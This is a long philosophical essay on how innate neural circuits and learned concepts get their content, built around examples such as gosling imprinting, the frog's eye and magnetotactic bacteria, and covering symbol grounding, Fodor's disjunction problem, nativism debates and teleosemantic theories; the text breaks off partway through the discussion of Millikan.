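# Symbol Grounding, Teleosemantics and the Content of Innate States

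## What it means for an innate state to be about something

Filial imprinting is the process by which a newly hatched goose, duck or chicken comes to follow one particular object, which in nature is nearly always its mother. A gosling hatches with no concept of its mother, but it has genetically specified circuits that respond to certain sights, and a short period in which it can learn from them. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, puts that period at 13 to 16 hours after hatching. A gosling that meets no goose in those hours may attach itself to another animal, a boot or a box.

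Those circuits seem to be about the mother, because getting the gosling to her is what they are good for and presumably why geese have them. But they also seem to be about anything that moves and looks roughly right, because that is all they can detect. The same puzzle comes up wherever evolution has equipped an animal to want or fear something it has not met yet.

An innate circuit is neural wiring whose response rule the genome specifies. A learned concept is a category in the model of the world that an individual builds from experience. The cue is the feature that an innate circuit can detect. The target is the thing that went with the cue in ancestral environments, and natural selection favoured the circuit because it helped animals respond to that thing. For the gosling, the cue is something like a moving outline, and the target is the mother.

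The cue that triggers an instinctive act can be very different from the act's target. In *The Companion in the Bird's World*, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz (1937) pointed out that such an act can succeed even if the animal never perceives its object as a thing, meaning a lasting unit in space and time. One of his examples is a sea urchin with an elaborate routine of defence and flight that is useful only against its chief enemy, a starfish. A single chemical in the mucus on the starfish's tentacles sets off the whole routine, so the urchin can escape without representing a whole starfish.

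### Content and error

In philosophy, the content of a mental state is what the state is about. Content matters because it determines what would make the state correct. Whether a belief is true, a perception accurate, or a desire satisfied depends on both its content and the world. For example, on a bright, freezing day, the belief that it is sunny is true, but the belief that it is hot is false.

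A state misrepresents when it occurs and the thing it represents is not there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of glimpsing crumpled paper blowing down the street and seeing it as a cat. The state is wrong because it represents a cat and the object is paper. Many philosophers hold that nothing counts as a representation unless it can go wrong like this. Smoke in a forest "means" fire only in the sense that where there is smoke there is fire, and it never misrepresents.

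When a gosling follows a box, its circuit's signal is false if the content is "mother", and the bird has made an error. If the content is "moving outline", the signal is true and the bird has merely had bad luck. Its behaviour and neural firing are the same in both cases.

If a scientist labelled the relevant cells in the gosling's brain "mother detectors", that would not explain what makes their states about the mother. The label, like a percent sign, has its meaning because people have agreed to use it that way. Nobody reads the gosling's brain states as signs, so if those states have content at all, they must have it without anyone's interpretation.

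### Why the cause of a state does not settle its content

The simplest theory is that a state means whatever causes it. Robert Cummins describes this "crude causal theory" in the chapter *Covariance II* and explains that it fails because of the disjunction problem.

Suppose some state X in a person's brain means dog. Dogs cause X, but on a dark evening a distant fox causes it too. We would ordinarily say that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog. But on the crude causal theory, X means whatever causes it, which includes foxes. X therefore means dog-or-fox, and the person is right because a fox is a dog-or-fox. The same reasoning can make any apparent mistake count as correct. The fact that foxes rarely cause X doesn't solve the problem because, as Cummins notes, one can always describe the circumstances in enough detail to make the effect reliable.

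Jerry Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, stated the problem in its general form and examined the obvious solutions. Fred Dretske had proposed that a state X gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that only dogs are around. After that period, an X caused by a fox is an error. Fodor answered that a fox wandering past at dusk during the lesson would also have caused X, so the training had linked X to dog-or-fox from the start. One could reply that the teacher would have corrected the pupil, but this relies on the teacher's intentions, which themselves have the kind of content the theory was supposed to explain.

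Another of Fodor's objections, which he treated only as a preliminary, was that innate information can never be false if error depends on a learning period. This objection matters most for the gosling, because its first response to a moving outline had no learning period. Fodor also objected that no principled line divides learning a symbol from using it. Imprinting is unusual because it does have a fairly sharp line between the two, but that does not rescue Dretske's proposal. If a box stood in front of the gosling during the critical hours, Dretske's rule implies that what the gosling learned is about a box, so it makes no mistake when it follows the box for weeks afterward.

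Another repair is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, which would exclude dusk and distance. Fodor doubted that anyone could say which conditions are normal without first knowing what a thing is for. A thermometer is for measuring air temperature, so a reading from a faulty tube is wrong. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both air temperature and the person's body heat, but the coin is not for measuring either, so there is no fact about which one it "really" registers. A thermometer gets its purpose from its makers, but an animal has no maker, so theories that appeal to purpose define it as the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait.

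Fodor later tried ranking the causes. On his account, foxes set off X only because dogs do, but dogs would still set off X if people learned to tell foxes apart, so X means dog. Cummins objected, using mice and shrews, that both animals set off the state through a shared look. Breaking the link between that look and the state stops both animals from setting it off, while changing how one animal looks leaves the other's effect intact. Fodor's ranking therefore works only if each of the two comparisons uses a different break. The objection is stronger for an innate circuit, because the shared look is the cue itself. The mother and the box both set off the circuit through their outline, so if any cause ranks first, it is the outline.

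The problem remains even if foxes never appear. A dog causes a pattern of light on the retina, and the pattern causes X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists as a separate test for any causal theory whether it can explain why X means dog and not retinal projection of a dog, when the projection causes X at least as reliably. This is the problem of cue and target again, in ordinary perception. According to the same entry, no solution is generally accepted.

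### The symbol grounding problem

Cognitive scientists met a related problem in thinking about computers. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching one set of shapes with another. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back shapes that, unknown to him, are excellent answers. He does everything a computer running the program would do, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, in which case he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

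The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) illustrated it first with the Chinese room and then with his own example of someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Harnad thought the task difficult but possible for someone who already has a language, since codebreakers do something similar by drawing on what they know of the world. He thought it impossible as a way of learning a first language, which is the position of a mind made only of symbols that it manipulates by shape alone.

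*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Searle aimed his argument at neural networks as well as symbolic programs, while Harnad's applied only to symbolic programs, and that Harnad thought his problem had a solution. Harnad did not think it was enough to give the stock answer that symbols need only connect to the world "in the right way", because he thought finding the right way was nearly the whole problem of cognition.

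His own proposal has layers. At the bottom are iconic representations, internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses. By comparing icons a person can judge whether two horses look alike. Icons cannot tell the person that something is a horse, because there are endlessly many of them and they shade into one another. For that the system needs categorical representations: filters that keep only the features which reliably separate horses from whatever the person might confuse with them. A name attached to such a filter is an elementary symbol. Composition does the rest. If "horse" and "stripes" each have a filter beneath them, then "zebra" can simply be "horse" plus "stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise the first one to come along. (The Chinese dictionary entry for zebra is in fact "striped horse".)

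In a blog post, *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, Harnad uses graphs to explain how many words need direct grounding. He treats a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps to define. The merry-go-round consists of the loops in this network. Mathematicians call the smallest set of words whose removal leaves no loops a minimum feedback vertex set. Someone who knows those words from experience can learn all the others from definitions. He also classes language models with dictionaries, as ungrounded tools for users who have grounding of their own.

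In the 1990 paper, Harnad allowed that some categorical representations may be innate, though he thought evolution could hardly have anticipated most of the categories people use. He also denied that a categorical representation means anything on its own. It sorts horses from non-horses, but until its name can combine with others into statements, it is only what he called "an inert taxonomy". By that standard, a gosling's innate mother detector would be connected to the world and still have no content. The standard is demanding, because most of what goes on in animals without language would also lack content.

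Harnad's learner also depends on feedback that a gosling lacks. It finds the right features with a neural network, which receives icons "paired with feedback indicating their names", so it is told which ones are horses, whereas nobody tells a gosling which ones are mothers. In the blog post, Harnad loosens the requirement by defining a category as a set of things with which one has to do this and not that, where "this" may be approaching or fleeing as well as naming. Feedback could then come from consequences, as when a berry makes an animal sick. But something in the animal has to register sickness as bad before the animal can learn from it, and a gosling that follows a box gets no comparable correction in the hours that matter.

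The most likely teacher is an innate circuit. In Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, a simple image processor in the optic tectum, a visual area of the bird's midbrain, uses crude rules to detect something mother-like. It then sends a teaching signal to a second circuit, which adjusts until it responds strongly to whatever is in view. The adjusting stops permanently when the critical period ends. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and has not tested it against the imprinting literature. He calls the second circuit MOMMY, but it would work the same way if he called it BOX.

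### Two questions under one name

Byrnes uses the term "symbol grounding problem" differently from Harnad. In his example, an acquaintance named Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks the listener is stupid. The remark hurts, and Byrnes attributes the hurt to an innate drive to feel liked or admired, with its circuitry in the hypothalamus or brainstem. But the listener's understanding of Rita, of politics and of what people imply is a pattern of activity that the cortex learned within one lifetime, so the genome cannot have specified a connection from those particular neurons to the innate circuit. Saying that a learning algorithm finds the connection is not a sufficient explanation, because the algorithm needs some signal to learn from.

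The wiring question is how an innate circuit comes to connect with the right learned concept. The content question is what the circuit's signal is about. The literature often treats them as one question, but answering one does not answer the other. When a gosling first sees its mother, it has no concept of her for the circuit to connect with. Its signal could still be about her, if content depends on what the circuit did for the gosling's ancestors. Some weeks later, the gosling may have a detailed concept of its mother, firmly linked to the circuit that makes it follow her. Even with the wiring as good as it could be, the innate signal that set it up may only ever have been about an outline.

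One possible answer is that the signal is about the target. The gosling following the box is then in error, which matches most people's first reaction. But this answer has to explain how a state can be about mothers when a box produces it just as a mother does. In a suggestive footnote, Harnad borrows from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People might have first applied the word "gold" only to fool's gold, and it could still have been the right word for real gold, because they had been trying to pick out real gold all along. A gosling is not trying to pick out anything in that sense, so on the target answer its evolutionary history has to determine what the signal is about, as the speakers' intentions do for "gold".

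Alternatively, the signal is about the cue, and the gosling has correctly detected a moving outline. This fits what the circuit can discriminate, and evolutionary history does not obviously count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a rival account of the frog that snaps at flies, on which selection favoured the frog's eye for locating black dots, and the frog gets fed because flies happen to look like black dots. The problem with the cue answer is that innate signals would hardly ever be wrong, even when they lead the animal to its death.

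Or the signal may have no determinate content. A participant in the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* argued that the natural relations philosophers appeal to, whether causal or evolutionary, cannot fix content as fine-grained as thought seems to need. Any such relation between a mental state and cows also holds between that state and undetached parts of cows. If the same problem applies to the gosling's circuit, we can say that the bird is following a box and that similar behavior mostly led its ancestors to follow their mothers, but there is no fact about whether the bird has made a mistake.

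## Arguments from development: can genes point to a concept not yet learned?

Young animals have preferences before they have learned much about the things they prefer. Two arguments start from this fact and reach opposite conclusions. One is that animals value the right things so reliably that they must start life with some concept of those things. The other is that the genome cannot attach a preference to a concept that has not yet formed, so whatever it specifies must be much cruder than a concept.

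### The argument from value

Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, wanted an argument for innate ideas that would succeed where Noam Chomsky's had stalled. Chomsky had argued that what children hear doesn't give them enough information to work out a grammar unless some of it is built in. Opponents could reply that the patterns of grammar are present in people's speech, and that a general learning procedure might one day find them. Tooby and colleagues therefore chose value as their example, because animals clearly acquire it even though it is not present in their surroundings at all.

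One argument for innate content begins with Hume's point that no description of how things are entails how they ought to be. An infant is something to care for to its mother, a meal to a predator and a home to a parasite. A man can be sexually attractive to his wife but not to his daughter. These values are not properties of the infant or the man that the eye could detect. A learning procedure with no built-in content, such as association or induction, can extract only what its input contains. It therefore cannot extract value, and an animal that learns what is good for it must start with some evaluations it did not learn.

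This conclusion is fairly modest, since anyone who explains learning by reward already assumes that some things are rewarding from the start. Tooby and colleagues likewise say that the sensible debate is about how large the innate core is. To estimate its size, they ask whether one standard could serve two purposes. Someone who judged food by its kindness and friends by their flavour would choose both badly, so food and friendship need separate innate standards. They also point out that children in American cities often come to fear snakes, spiders and the dark, but rarely fear the cars, stoves and stairs that actually injure them. A learner without built-in content should show the opposite pattern.

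Tooby and colleagues then argue from values to concepts. An evaluation affects behaviour only if it applies to something, so natural selection can't make animals avoid snakes without also building in some way of recognising them. They call the result "a snake concept, albeit a skeletally specified one". By the same reasoning, sexual attraction requires ways of telling humans from other animals, adults from children and the healthy from the sick. The list of such concepts grows quickly, and they end up endorsing "massive nativism".

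This step is weaker than the ones before it because its proponents require so little for something to count as a concept. They expect evolution to favour what they call a minimal sufficient specification, the simplest machinery that picks out the right things by some feature those things reliably had. A developing circuit for sexual attraction might need, in principle, only a single sensory cue that separates males from females, and a richer template could then form around whatever the cue picks out. Their snake system is likewise an innate circuit that responds to a cue, attaching the tag "snake" to anything with the right look and movement. If a cue is enough to trigger the evaluation, the argument has shown that evaluations of cues are innate. The fact that value cannot be learned does not settle whether the tag means *snake* or only *wriggling thing*.

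Tooby and colleagues do have an answer, but it is an additional premise. They imagine a neural register that evolved to regulate sleep and switches between zero at night and one by day. What the register refers to, they propose, is the states of the world it evolved to track. They treat the input criteria that switch it as a separate component of its meaning, along with the actions it regulates and the inferences that draw on it. Reference on this account goes with the target and the input criteria are the cue, so a snake tag refers to snakes even when a garden hose sets it off. (A footnote complicates this. There they say that reference makes sense because it coordinates systems of representation within the animal, and not because it relates a representation to the world.)

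In one of their examples, the shortest path home runs under a tree that might hold a leopard. A detour uses a few extra calories, while meeting a leopard could be fatal, so the best design raises an alarm and avoids the tree even if the leopard is absent 999 times in 1,000. If the alarm means "leopard", it is almost always false even though it works exactly as it should, whereas it is almost always true if it means something weaker, such as "not worth the risk". We can't tell which it means by counting how often a leopard is there when the alarm goes off.

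Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, questions how much Tooby and colleagues treat as innate. Their kind of theory divides the mind into many evolved modules, and decisive evidence for particular modules is hard to find. The best-known module supposedly detects people who cheat in cooperative ventures, but small bands of hunter-gatherers who depended on one another may have had little cheating to detect. Humans also live everywhere from the tropics to the Arctic, which is hard to explain with modules that evolved on the savannah. These objections weaken the case for some innate evaluations, but not for all of them. Cain also notes that innate evaluations can be useful because learning takes time, and a learner may not survive long enough to learn that something is deadly.

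### The argument from addresses

The opposing argument concerns how genes could wire the brain. Most adults have a concept of death and are afraid of dying. For their genes to have connected the two, the genome would have to specify a circuit that becomes active when, and only when, a person thinks about death.

The concept of death is a pattern of activity that the cortex acquires by learning. Which neurons take part depends on the person's initial fine wiring, which is probably close to random, and on everything the person has experienced since. Genes, however, work through rules that do not depend on experience, such as that cells of one type grow connections to cells of another. Nothing distinguishes the neurons that will later stand for death until the person learns the concept, and even then only their role in that person's thinking sets them apart. Growth rules can't target cells by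 that role. So the genome can't wire fear to the concept of death, though it can wire fear to a loud noise or to something large approaching fast, because signals from the ears and eyes arrive along nerves that run to much the same places in everyone.

Engineers have the same difficulty with artificial neural networks. Before training, they cannot write code to read off a network's concept of a tree, because they don't know which units will encode it.

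The strength of this argument depends on how much people differ in where they store a concept. On a coarse scale they are fairly similar. Language, for instance, occupies roughly the same regions in most people, and the concept of death may well end up in the same part of the temporal lobe. But a region contains millions of neurons, and two people are very unlikely to use the same ones for the same idea. Some people differ even on the coarse scale. In people blind from birth, much of the cortex that would have handled vision takes on other functions. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people store the concept of a person would therefore probably miss it in blind people, even though they care about others as much as anyone does.

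In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes starts from similar premises but treats the result as a puzzle to solve. He describes the learned world-model as an unlabeled data structure, probably several gigabytes in size. Rita's insulting remark is one firing pattern somewhere in that structure, and somehow it sets off the drive to feel liked or admired.

The puzzle depends on that drive being innate. Byrnes notes that very young children crave admiration even when nothing practical depends on it. Adults do too, and Byrnes says he would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could do more for him. The craving also varies widely between people and seems to be nearly absent in some psychopaths. Byrnes thinks this variation makes it look more like sensitivity to pain or hunger than like a learned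 trick such as scratching an itch with one's fingernails, which practically everybody picks up. This evidence is not conclusive, since children might learn from those around them that the regard of famous people matters. But if he is right about the drive, something connects it with thoughts as abstract as Rita's opinion of the listener, and any theory on which no such connection is possible must be wrong. He concedes that one could instead reject the premise that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch.

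### Ways around the missing address

The argument from addresses rules out a fixed connection from an innate circuit to a learned concept, but not everything else the genome might build.

For example, the genome could specify a method of searching. Imagine, unrealistically, that a brain came with ten stored pictures of trees. Once the cortex had learned about the world, a search could find the neurons that responded most strongly to all ten and connect them to other neurons. The pictures would only have to fit the person's tree concept better than any of the person's other concepts, not define what a tree is. One could try to specify death the same way, as something that follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and makes those it happens to stop doing anything. But illness, sleep and action are mostly learned concepts too, so the genome can't specify where they are in the brain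 either. The method works best for things that an animal can recognise by sight, sound or smell, so it still depends on cues.

Genes might also point to a learned concept through the body. The circuits that regulate hunger, fear and mating are at least as old as the cortex, and the cortex constantly receives signals about the state of the body and learns to predict them. When someone meets a menacing stranger with a knife, their heart races, so ordinary learning links the concept of such a person to the fear circuits without any circuit having to locate the concept. This mechanism is more plausible than stored pictures, and it resembles Byrnes's own proposals, in which an innate signal trains a learned circuit to predict it. It still needs something to make the heart race the first time, before the person has learned what is menacing.

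A third possibility is that the genome determines where in the brain a piece of information will be stored, and experience supplies the information. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, describes how a Saharan desert ant leaves its nest, wanders until it finds food, and then walks straight home. The ant keeps a running tally of its distance and direction from the nest, using the position of the sun and an estimate of its steps. Genes could not contain the location of the nest, but they can presumably build the circuit that keeps the tally and connect it to the behaviour of walking home. This behaviour is innate but depends on learned information, and nothing has to search the ant's brain for that information because it is always in the same place. However, the ant needs only a distance and a direction, and it is much less clear that a circuit built in advance could hold a thought such as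 "Rita thinks I'm stupid".

Some of the connections people want to explain may also not exist. Almost anyone who wants anything has a reason to avoid dying once they understand what death is, so a fear of death could follow from other wants without any circuit devoted to it. Very small children put themselves in mortal danger without seeming afraid. Admiration is a better test case, because people want it even when it gets them nothing else.

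### What heritable values show

Behaviour genetics supplies an objection to the argument from addresses. Across the thousands of human traits that twin researchers have measured, genetic differences account for about half the variation on average. Political, religious and moral values are also moderately heritable, and growing up in the same household often makes less difference to them than one might expect. The objection is that genes evidently influence what people think about abstract matters, so they should be able to point to abstract concepts.

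Genes probably influence opinions by changing what a person finds rewarding, without specifying any concept. If one child enjoys order and routine more than another, the two will probably choose different friends and books over the years, and eventually hold different opinions. If this is right, genetic influence on such traits should increase as people grow up and choose more of their own surroundings, and in general it does. Similarly, genes that affect a person's sense of beauty may well contribute to their liking a particular river, without any gene being specifically for liking that river.

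Heritability is also a poor guide to how directly genes act. It is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Nearly everyone is born with two feet, and most people with fewer have lost one to an accident or illness, so the number of feet is barely heritable, even though genes make people grow feet. Similarly, high heritability does not show that genes act directly on a value. Better evidence would be a gene whose only effect was to change how its carriers thought about one abstract matter, such as the pursuit of power.

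A related objection is that genes can build a spine or retina without locating the finished structure, so there is no reason to require them to locate values. But spines form in the same place in every embryo, following chemical signals that do not depend on what the animal will later see and hear. A neural pattern that stands for Rita's low opinion, however, forms only in people who have met Rita.

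### The learning and steering subsystems

The argument from addresses assumes that some parts of the brain learn their contents while others follow the genome's instructions. Byrnes calls the first group the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. The second, the steering subsystem, includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and determines what the animal finds good or bad. Because the steering subsystem cannot simply read the cortex's concepts, it needs sensory systems of its own. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives the example of the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system separate from the visual cortex.

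Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, connect this division with recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons into types by the genes they express. The atlases show that the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum repeat largely the same types with modest local variations, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a great many small and sharply distinct types. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be the most varied part, and one estimate allowed it as many as 1,000 types. Comparing regions of different sizes, Chen and Macosko find that the number of types in the learning subsystem rises much more slowly than the number of neurons, while in the steering subsystem it rises faster.

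They explain the difference by what each part has to do. A general learning procedure can work on faces or music with the same hardware, so a bigger cortex is mostly more of the same. Innate reactions are all different. Even swallowing requires a brainstem circuit that activates dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinates them with breathing to keep food out of the airway. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering subsystem can produce thirst, itch or nausea.

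Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring their idea of the two subsystems, so their agreement with him is not independent support. But the atlases are independent, and they somewhat strengthen the argument from addresses. A cell type with its own pattern of gene expression carries a chemical label that growing connections can recognise. The hypothalamus has many such labels. If what a patch of cortex represents depends mostly on its inputs, as Chen and Macosko hold, then there is no "death neuron" type for a connection to find. Still, a count of cell types can't prove that the cortex has no innate concepts, because evolution could wire a few common types together in many ways.

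We can infer even less about content from the count. Suppose that activating a group of cells makes a mouse drink. Their activity might be about water, the concentration of the blood, or drinking, and the cells would have the same label in each case. Chen and Macosko mention caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat time their growth by temperature. Climate change has made the two timings diverge, but the caribou still follow day length. We can describe their urge to move as correctly registering day length or as wrongly indicating that food is ready, and we could not choose between these descriptions even with a complete list of their cell types.

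### If some concepts are innate

The wiring problem would be smaller if some concepts did not have to be learned. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, argues that infants have innate representations of objects, agents and number, which she calls core cognition. She calls them innate because infants do not learn the input analysers, the mechanisms that pick out the things a representation refers to. She is not claiming that babies are born thinking about any particular object. Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, counts six systems of this kind and places them between perception and explicit concepts.

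Cain recounts a 1985 experiment on the concept of an object. Four-month-old infants watched a screen swing through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a block in its path. In one version, the screen rose, hid the block and stopped against it. In the other, the experimenters secretly removed the block, so the screen swung through the space where it had been. The infants looked longer at this seemingly impossible event, which suggests that they expected the hidden block to still be there.

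Carey recognises that infants could learn a lot in four months, so she appeals to other evidence. Newly hatched chicks also represent objects, which shows that evolution can build the necessary machinery. In human infants, several expectations about objects appear together at about two months. By then babies have seen things disappear behind other things thousands of times, but have rarely seen a solid object go into a container. If they were learning each regularity from examples, they should learn the common ones first. Carey also knew of no learning mechanism that could take a creature without language from shapes and movements to the concept of an object.

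That last point depends on what anyone has come up with so far, and Carey's critics have offered alternatives. Mandler (2011), in *A leaner nativist solution to the origin of concepts*, proposes that a single innate mechanism may be enough if it simplifies what infants see into a few basic notions about space and time. Landy, Allen and Anderson, in *Conceptual discontinuity involves recycling old processes in new domains*, doubt that each core system has its own analyser. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, Carey (2011) replies to Mandler that a mechanism might well extract the pattern common to all cases of one thing striking another and setting it moving, but asks what would make that pattern a representation of *causing*.

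Carey's own answer is that meaning comes partly from the role a representation plays in thought and action, and that some of this role is innate. Indigo buntings, a migratory songbird, learn which point the night sky turns around, and they have an innate disposition to steer by it. People have a mechanism that extracts the average look of a set of similar images, but it works just as well on meaningless checkerboards, and nothing innate gives its output a meaning. Carey also describes an account of depth perception on which infants start with a few innate cues to depth and use them to learn others. If that is right, the infant's system represents depth rather than any one cue, because the cues change while the use of the output stays the same. A sceptic could still say that it represents one cue or another, which is the disjunction problem again, but that description doesn't explain why the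 infant adds those particular cues.

An innate analyser with a fixed output would remove part of the wiring problem. If newborns have a working detector for agents, the genome can connect it to circuits for fear or affection, much as it can connect the eye to the superior colliculus. This would help explain why babies respond to people at all, but it would explain little of the sting of Rita's remark. An agent detector can register that somebody is there and perhaps what she is trying to do, but nobody's list of core systems includes a detector for what her view of an election implies about the listener's intelligence.

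Fodor's nativism went much further. He thought that people could learn a concept only by forming and testing hypotheses about what it applies to, and that they must already have the concepts needed to frame those hypotheses. Carey makes a similar point that a child deciding whether "blicket" means animal, dog or dalmatian must already have all three concepts. Children could build most concepts from a small innate stock if those concepts were combinations of simpler ones, but attempts to define most words in simpler terms have failed. Fodor concluded that most of the concepts expressed by single words are innate, and that experience triggers them rather than teaching them, much as seeing something move triggers a gosling to follow it.

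Evolution probably did not prepare anyone for electrons or carburettors. Fodor himself also came to take seriously the problem that people generally acquire the concept of a doorknob from doorknobs. This is to be expected if they learn the concept, but if experience merely triggered it, the trigger could be anything. Carey avoids Fodor's conclusion by proposing another kind of learning, Quinian bootstrapping, in which a child first picks up a set of symbols, such as the counting words in order, and only later works out what they mean. This requires words or other external symbols, so it is not available to young infants or geese.

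Even if Fodor were right, the wiring problem might remain, because an innate concept need not sit in the same place in every brain. His view neatly describes the gosling, which would hatch with a dormant concept of its mother that a passing box could trigger by mistake. But something would still have to make the dormant state a concept of the mother rather than of moving outlines, whether its role in the gosling's life or the history of selection behind it.

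## Theories of what innate perceptual signals represent

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which the content of a state depends on its biological function. It suits innate circuits well because a newly hatched gosling's circuits can have functions that come from its evolutionary history, before it has learned anything. Defenders of teleosemantics disagree about whether this history makes an innate signal represent the target or only the cue. They have mostly argued over the example of a frog snapping at flies, where the target is the fly and the cue is a small, dark, moving shape.

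### What a function is

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright explained the difference with two conditions. The function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. The thumping meets only the first condition, since hearts exist because they pump blood.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes problems with both conditions. The first requires the effect to occur, so a heart too damaged to pump would not have the function of pumping and could not count as malfunctioning. The second is too loose. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, the current flows because he is holding on, and he is still holding on because the current flows. Conducting electricity would therefore be the function of his grip.

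Later accounts drop the first condition and replace the vague "because" with natural selection. Karen Neander (1991) defines a part's function, called a selected-effect function, as whatever parts of that type did that helped an animal's ancestors pass on their genes and led selection to favour the genes for the part. Ruth Millikan defends a similar account that also allows for functions that come from learning. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because selection favoured pineal glands for doing so. Selection also favoured the forelimbs of penguins' distant ancestors for flying, so penguins' flippers would seem to have the function of flying. The usual solution is to count only recent selection.

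Teleosemantics uses the difference between what a part does and what it is for to explain how a signal can be wrong. But malfunction and error may not be the same. A frog with healthy eyes will snap at a pellet on the end of a wire. Either the frog has made no error, because nothing in it has malfunctioned, or a signal can be false even when every part that produced it worked properly. Much of the disagreement between the theories comes from this choice.

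### The frog's eye

A frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, and it will leap at anything that is the size of an insect and moves like one. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve while using magnets to move objects across the inner surface of a grey metal hemisphere placed around its eye.

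They found four kinds of fibre and considered the net convexity detectors the most remarkable. One of these fires when a small dark object enters its patch of the visual field, and keeps firing if the object stops there. It does not respond to a straight edge. When they moved a dark square 8 degrees wide through a patch of about 7 degrees, the fibre responded if a corner came first but not if a side did. It responded more to jerky movement than to smooth movement. It did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye. It responded very well when they moved a fly-sized object over the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

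Lettvin and colleagues called these fibres "net convexity detectors", which describes the cue, a small dark shape with a curved edge. They were also tempted to call them "bug perceivers", after the target. Their recordings were consistent with both descriptions.

Lettvin and his colleagues thought that the framework in which a frog sees each point was "genetically built in". In a few frogs they cut the optic nerve and waited about three months. The fibres grew back to the brain regions where they had originally ended, and each kind of fibre returned to its own layer. These frogs had been able to see before the operation, so the experiment doesn't exclude every influence of experience, but it is hard to see how experience could guide a fibre back to the correct layer.

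Philosophers usually simplify the case by imagining a cell whose firing, R, makes the frog's tongue strike at one particular place. They ask what R represents.

### Dretske and the distal content problem

Fred Dretske started from a relation he called indication. A signal indicates a condition if, given suitable background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the signal occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as nothing else ever rings it. In Dretske's example, it would stop indicating this if squirrels began to ring doorbells because people had started making them out of nuts.

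A state indicates a fly only if there is a fly, so indication cannot be false. In 1986 Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Selection can favour a state because it indicated something in the past, and the state misrepresents if it later occurs without that thing.

On Dretske's proposal, what the frog's R represents depends on what R indicated while selection was favouring it, which leaves three candidates. R indicated something small, dark and moving, and it also indicated a certain pattern of light on the retina. If ancestral frogs sometimes snapped at drifting seeds, R did not strictly indicate food, but it did indicate food if the background circumstances include an absence of seeds.

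Dretske recognised the difficulty and illustrated it with ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which respond to magnetic north and so direct the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upward to their death. This is a natural case of misrepresentation if the magnetosomes have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment. But we can equally well say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do correctly near the bar magnet.

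This is the distal content problem. The bacteria can detect the distant sediment only by detecting something nearer, such as the direction of magnetic north, so selection for indicating one is also selection for indicating the other. A second sensor would not solve the problem, because if the bacteria could also find the sediment by its darkness, their state might represent "magnetic north or reduced light" rather than the sediment.

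Dretske's solution was to require learning. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same distant thing, no fixed list of nearer things will match what its state has the function of indicating. This is an open-ended ability to add signs, unlike the learning period that Fodor attacked. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, when the list of signs an animal has used is complete. Dretske could reply that signs the animal might have learned also count, but Loewer was not sure this would work.

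A frog with a fixed reflex does not meet the requirement, and neither does a gosling's mother detector before the gosling has learned anything, so neither would have determinate content. Carey's infants, who use a few innate depth cues to learn others, might meet it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske seems to have dropped the requirement as a general condition on content by 1988, though he still held that only learning gives a state the kind of content that explains behaviour. Dropping the requirement brings back the question of how an innate detector could represent anything distant.

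### Consumers and producers

Millikan's theory starts with how an animal uses a signal. Every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and the two have evolved or learned to cooperate. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, it is the producer, and the nearby beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) applies the same analysis to a monkey's call, whose content depends on what the monkeys that hear it do.

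We find a signal's content by looking at past occasions when its consumers' response helped them and asking what the signal had to correspond to for the response to help. Diving in response to a tail slap helped beavers when danger was nearby, so the slap means danger at that place and time. It would mean this even if most slaps were false alarms.

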